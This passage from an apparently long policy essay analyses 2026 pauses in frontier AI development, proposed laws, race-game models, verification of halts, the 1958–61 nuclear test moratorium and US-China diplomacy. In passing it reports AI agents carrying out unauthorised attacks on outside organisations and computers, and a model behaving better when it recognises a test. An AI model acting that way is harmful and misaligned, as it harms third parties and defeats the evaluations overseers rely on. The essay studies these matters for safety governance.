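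Amodei writes that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. That makes it unusual among the year's halts, although models from both companies had attacked outside organisations over the preceding summer. The delay covers only part of the work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic postponed the general release of some other advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

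Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. He has not said what would satisfy the company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Nine months after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic accepted its longest announced delay of the year. OpenAI, which had left its pledge for Critical models in place, also paused after a bad summer. The evidence covers only two companies and one year, but it suggests that a framework's wording is a poor guide to whether a company will pause. Recent events and the views of company leaders seem to have mattered more.

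The record is also incomplete. Companies tend to announce the pauses they make, but if an engineer at either company asked for a halt in 2026 and a manager refused, the public may never hear of it.

All of these halts were short compared with those in state programmes. NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months after Challenger, and Los Alamos took about three years to return its plutonium plant to full operation. Eleven days is enough to patch software and close network connections, but not to work out why a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If a gate stopped a company over a problem like that, the company would face a much harder choice than any it faced in 2026.

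### Limits for everybody

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They argued that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of humanity's future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

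InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The writer Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold that requires proof of safety can stop a project for a long time, but he has a point if the companies both set the thresholds and decide when to raise them.

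Perplexity, OpenAI's suggested measure of capability, would also have missed a lot of past progress. In the scores OpenAI recently published, GPT-5.2 does about as well as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from models that reason step by step, so a gate set at a score slightly better than GPT-4's might have let all of it through. Scores then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, so the same gate would have worked better in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern in the scores is partly a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test the models on.

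Amodei prefers laws to voluntary standards, because he thinks one company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. He still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His other reasons for continuing are the benefits of AI and his belief that safe AI is possible, and neither depends on what rivals do. thezvi would therefore like him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

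Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, but Amodei doesn't suggest values. thezvi agrees with much of this but warns that a determined company could game the risk assessments, and that mandatory tests achieve little unless someone must act on a bad result.

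Amodei's most specific idea is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to help build more advanced models. Researchers would have time to study the model before it influenced its successor, and people could keep developing that successor with older tools. This would disrupt development less than stopping all work and would fit well with Hastings-Woodhouse's limit on how much a project's own models may speed up development.

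A waiting period is a weak gate by itself, because the model passes when the time runs out even if nobody has learned anything. Amodei would let an agency extend the period. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants for everyone, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much caution a company will accept alone.

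Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, his bill would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department set safety requirements. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, and executives who broke the law would face decades in prison. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

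Both Sanders and Amodei wrote their rules for companies. If Congress passed either set and the government later built AGI in one of its own agencies, the rules might not apply to the most powerful project in the country. A contractor might also argue that work it did on government orders was exempt. Legislators could avoid this by applying the law to any developer, including a federal agency, that trains a model above a given capability.

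### How a state project would differ

The main weakness at OpenAI and Anthropic was that the managers who halted work also wanted the next model and decided when to restart. Unless a statute prevented it, the director of a government project would be in the same position and would have the same reasons to pause only the part that had just failed. The easiest halt is to cancel a public release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a classified project has none. Any equivalent gate would have to restrict the project's own staff, who need the model to do their work.

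A government project would also lack much of the outside pressure that surrounded the company pauses. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them can complain in public or stop buying its products. The victims of a classified model might be other government agencies, which could do neither.

Recruitment is another source of pressure. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down often became interested in it too after hearing their reason. thezvi accepts that this happens but considers the resulting standards far too low. A researcher inside a single national project could still resign, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did, but could not easily join a more careful competitor.

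Some safeguards would be easier for the state than for companies. It could build its data centres without outside network connections, which would remove the most direct route OpenAI's agents took to other people's computers. It wouldn't need sales to pay for the next training run, so a six-month halt would not risk bankrupting it. The agencies involved could also agree on common limits without the antitrust relief that companies may need, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

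The largest possible gain is the absence of a domestic rival. OpenAI says it worried about losing ground while it paused, and Anthropic made its pledge depend on having a lead. Neither reason would apply at home if one project did all frontier work in the United States. But the project's leaders could make a similar pledge depend on a lead over a foreign rival. Intelligence analysts would then estimate the size of that lead, and a safety board confined to technical questions might have no right to see how they had reached their estimate.

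## Could a state project halt at a gate while rivals keep going?

If the safety board refuses to approve a training run, the president will ask what a foreign rival will do while the project is paused. The case for waiting depends mainly on how large the project's lead is and how bad its leaders think losing would be.

### A simple model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

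A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when these effects balance, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

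If every team's capability is public, a leader who is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, because at that level the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a leader ahead by 1 takes every precaution.

The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, which means that a team gains half as much from dropping every precaution as it would from the largest possible lead in capability.

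| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make a disaster more likely, although two teams that know nothing take every precaution at either level of enmity. Information raises the risk too, which is less obvious. A team that knows it is in a close race cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a level that suits an average race. (This is not universal. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private.)

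The model only partly supports merging AI companies into one state project. A merger reduces the number of teams, but it may raise enmity if it turns a commercial race into a national one. With full information, going from five teams with enmity e = 0.5 to two with e = 1 lowers the risk only from 45 to 42 per cent.

The model also assumes that teams choose their safety level once and can't stop halfway, inspect each other or make a deal. But a board at a gate decides partway through the race, after it has seen some test results.

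### One decision in numbers

Suppose the project's current model has behaved oddly in tests and the board must decide whether to allow the next training run. All the numbers in this example are invented. As in the race model, the project's own success is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth v, or 1 − e. If the project proceeds, it succeeds with probability 0.8. Halting for more research would raise that to 0.9, but the rival would then overtake the project with probability q. The rival is less careful and avoids catastrophe with probability 0.7.

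Value of proceeding = 0.8

Value of halting = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.7vq

Continuing is worth 0.8. If v = 0.5, halting is worth 0.9 − 0.55q, so it is better only if q is below about 0.18. If v = 1, halting is worth 0.9 − 0.2q, so it is better even at q = 0.4, where it is worth 0.82.

The chance of being overtaken depends largely on the lead. The next table gives guesses for q at three leads, assuming a six-month halt. Halting is better wherever the value is above 0.8.

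| Lead | q | Value of halting if v = 0 | If v = 0.5 | If v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 6 months | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A government with a year's lead should halt, even if it dreads losing. If the lead is only three months, proceeding is better even for a government that doesn't care who wins, because the rival would probably take over and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Fear of losing changes the decision only in the middle row, where halting would cut the overall chance of catastrophe from 20 to 16 per cent, but a government with v = 0.5 would still proceed because it cares so much about who wins.

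The case for halting also depends on the board's evidence. If alarming test results lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, a government with v = 0.5 should halt unless q exceeded about 0.73. A project weakens its own case for halting if it gives its alignment team too few chips. If the shortage meant that a halt would raise the chance of success only from 0.8 to 0.82, halting would make sense only for q below about 0.04.

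A unilateral halt that lasts for years is much harder to justify. As q approaches 1, halting is worth only 0.7v, or 0.35 for a government with v = 0.5. Such a government would proceed even with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules could easily require a halt of that length, so her design needs its plan to seek a treaty with China.

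### Spending a lead on safety

The most optimistic answer to the race is to get far ahead and then slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, gives a fuller version called Plan B. The US government would build a lead of at least a year without any strong international agreement. It would develop the most controllable AGI it could, then "burn" the lead by having that AGI do alignment research. It would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, such as Chinese ones. (The labels have since moved. In the group's July 2026 scenario, Plan B means sabotaging China and Plan C means spending some of the lead on safety, according to a summary by Timewell.)

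A one-year lead leaves time for only a few reviews. If effective compute rises a hundredfold and the board takes three months at each gate, a gate at every fourfold increase would use nine months of the lead. A gate at every doubling would take 18 months, so the project would lose its lead before it finished. It could also lose its entire lead overnight if a spy copied the model's weights.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that American leaders would give up any of the lead for safety. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Congress could help a little by fixing in advance how long the board may hold the project at a gate for a given size of lead, so that the president doesn't have to start deciding how to use the lead when a rival is already close.

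Marsh worries most about how Plan B would end. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either coming and escalate towards war. The two governments could also make a deal late in the race, but by then both would have had years to build and hide chips. Marsh thinks an agreement to slow down, which he calls Plan A, would at least halve the existential risk compared with Plan B. Most of the AI Futures staff share that judgement, but nobody has measured the difference in risk.

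A bigger US lead also has an unclear effect on the chance of an agreement, because it would give China more reason to want one and the United States less. It could persuade China to negotiate if China were the reluctant party, but it could tempt Washington to back out if both sides were already willing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build it would gain a military advantage big enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments understand this.

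Katzke and Futerman reply that if both assumptions are true, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. An AI that could overpower every army would also be especially dangerous to lose control of, and it would probably have improved too fast for control methods to keep up. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in their own country. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem with rivals, because keeping spies out gives a rival more reason to attack, and failing to keep them out lets it keep pace.

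Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. (In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did.)

They add that verification doesn't have to be perfect. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is above 1/9. But the threshold is this low because of the payoffs they chose. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 1/2.

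The best reply is that the situation may not be a trust dilemma. It comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that favours a moratorium and has not been peer reviewed. The paper models two states that can each race or pause, and uses C for the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of a safe win. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

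A simplified version shows how much depends on C. Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Each state wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a state that races alone wins nine times out of ten.

| What the rival does | Value of pausing | Value of racing | Racing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
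| Pauses | 0.5 | 0.765 − 0.135C | C is below about 2 |
| Races | 0.1 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C | C is below about 22 |

If C is between 2 and 22, the states are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 22, each state pauses whatever the other does. Below 2, each races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption" and expect mainly when the states are nearly level. They also describe "Subversion", in which the leader is worried enough to pause but the state behind it keeps going because it sees a chance to catch up. A board that stopped an American project would be in the leader's position if China cared less about losing control.

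Preemption is more likely if states think the way Katzke and Futerman describe. They assume that a government treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, like human extinction. If the two are equally bad, C is 0. They give an example in which racing looks rational because the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. In their model, mutual restraint removes the reason to race, because nobody builds superintelligence and both states are secure. A six-month halt at a gate gives neither state that security, because the race resumes afterwards.

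So Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger as a case for a treaty than as a reason for one project to pause alone. It also concerns superintelligence, whereas they accept that AGI might spread through the economy gradually and give no one a decisive advantage. In that case, a rival reaching AGI a few months earlier would be much less frightening, and a halt would be much easier to defend.

Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is still limited, though they cite surveys and expert statements as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI.

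### Proving that the project has stopped

A government might be willing to halt its project but fail to convince rivals that the halt is real. Rivals that don't believe it will keep racing, so the project loses time and gets nothing in return.

A halt is easy to announce, and outsiders can't tell when it ends. OpenAI, for example, resumed training three weeks before it said so. As evidence, a government could show the rival the test results that led to the halt. This might persuade the rival's scientists that their own model has the same fault. But they would also learn from a detailed account of a dangerous ability that it is achievable, and perhaps how to achieve it. The safest thing to share is probably a test that the rival can run on its own models.

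Proof that the chips are idle would be more convincing, but the state would have to let its rival inspect them. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance may also reveal things that threaten the inspected state's security. The problem is worst when a technology has military and civilian uses that look alike. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that states could control AI in general. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because training it would need huge data centres that satellites can see.

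This helps less with a halt at a gate, because the data centre already exists and looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or running an old one. A state project could make inspection easier by keeping its training chips in separate buildings from the chips that serve the armed forces, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, but it would have to decide this before construction.

Marsh proposes two preparations. The first is a register of powerful AI chips that records where each one is and who owns it. The second is a kit that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that a country could stop training without switching off systems that people use every day. An agency would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors for the kits.

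The most detailed plan for a verified slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to *AI 2040*. They would move these chips to data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement that would halt dangerous AI development. Verification is also central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

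The AI Futures group calculates that a country with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. A training run that takes three months on all of a country's chips would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years, on 1.5 per cent of them. But if better algorithms doubled each chip's effective output every year, the same run would take less than four years. A verified halt must therefore also slow research on algorithms, which inspectors can't count.

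In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the group itself gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and puts the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. He objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. The technical proposals could still be useful for a shorter and narrower halt if the project starts on them early, because a board that stops a training run can't wait two years for the equipment that would prove it had stopped.

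### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without any inspections. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, but resumed that autumn. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped.

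The talks got stuck on verification. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had agreed on a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but data from American underground tests that October suggested that small explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union suspected them of wanting to spy.

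The parties also had to decide what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out about 35 tiny experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, to check that weapons would not go off in an accident. President Eisenhower had decided that these were not tests. An AGI project would face the same difficulty, because some alignment research requires training a model, and a rival could reasonably suspect that safety was only an excuse to keep training.

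At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 to prepare for new tests, and announced the decision at the end of August. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

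The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. That March, President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and he vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". A halted AGI project would have similar trouble keeping its engineers, and if it kept them busy preparing to resume, the rival would have good reason to doubt the halt.

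In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most such tests from outside each other's borders. They left out underground tests because they still disagreed about inspections.

The moratorium shows that rivals can stop for a useful length of time with little more than trust between them. It lasted far longer than any AI company's pause. But each side already had enough weapons to deter the other, so when the Soviet Union surprised the United States by resuming tests in 1961, the United States lost some time and was embarrassed, but it could still defend itself. A government that believed the first AGI would decide everything would probably not take that chance. Training is also easier to hide than an explosion in the atmosphere.

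### Threatening to sabotage the rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a different way to restrain a race. They argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

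A project stopped at a gate could use sabotage to keep a rival from overtaking it. In the worked decision, if v = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the government would rather proceed. If sabotage could reduce q to 0.1, halting would be worth about 0.85 and would become the better choice. But sabotage can also start a war. If a war would be as bad as a catastrophe, a chance of war above about 5 per cent would cancel the whole gain.

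It is also unclear whether the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless computer research. They add that this could change if one side's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly. By then there might be little time to send a warning. Marsh thinks sabotage gains much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a world war.

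Sabotage could also make safety decisions harder. If a foreign agency secretly corrupted a training run, the model might behave strangely, and the board would have to work out whether the cause was an alignment failure or an attack. A state that expects sabotage will hide its data centres, which makes them harder to inspect under any later agreement.

### Who should estimate the rival's progress?

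A small change in the estimated lead can reverse the decision. In the worked example with v = 0.5, a government that estimates q at 0.1 should halt, and one that estimates it at 0.25 should proceed. Nobody could measure q that precisely, so a director who wanted to continue would only have to argue for the upper end of the range of good-faith estimates.

This is the strongest reason for Hastings-Woodhouse's separate geopolitics division. American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s show what can happen without such separation. The Air Force was building long-range missiles, and its intelligence staff generally gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the intelligence agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles.

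Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern today. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and would profit from a race. Some of these people may sincerely believe what they say, so punishing liars would not solve the problem.

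Moving the analysts to another office is only a first step, because one person can easily end up in charge of both roles. Jay Clayton currently oversees the American intelligence agencies and leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose task is to keep the country ahead. If the force ever ran an AGI project, the same person would be responsible for both winning the race and estimating how close it was. Congress could avoid this by having the analysts also report to the intelligence committees and the safety board, and by requiring them to give their estimates as ranges and record any dissent.

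Better intelligence about a rival can lead to more caution or less. In the race model, a leader who learns that the rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. But if the lead is large, the president needs good intelligence to know that there is time to wait.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The American position is openly competitive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he has argued that a slowdown could hand Chinese firms an advantage. When Trump put Clayton in charge of the new force in October 2026, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." Khaleej Times also quotes Clayton as saying that coming second would increase the risks, especially from adversaries, and that coming first would make it easier to deal with them.

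That argument treats speed as a form of safety. It is sound if the main danger is a hostile state with better AI, but it fails if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, because building one first gives no protection. Clayton addresses v and q from the worked decision, but not whether a halt could raise 0.8 to 0.9.

American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric about an AGI race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rival buy those chips.

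China's intentions are harder to read. Rendall and colleagues don't think it is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour, and they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a path towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, not a state project, but an American analyst could still cite it as evidence that China is racing.

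After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither a dialogue nor an incident channel limits anyone's training runs or gives inspectors access to a data centre.

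Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a group outside government, had already proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. Marsh suggests a more modest first agreement. The two countries would tell each other about their progress and let each other verify what happens in their largest data centres, but the agreement would not limit development. Such an agreement would be a natural subject for the dialogue and would give a later American safety board some way to show Beijing that a halt was real.
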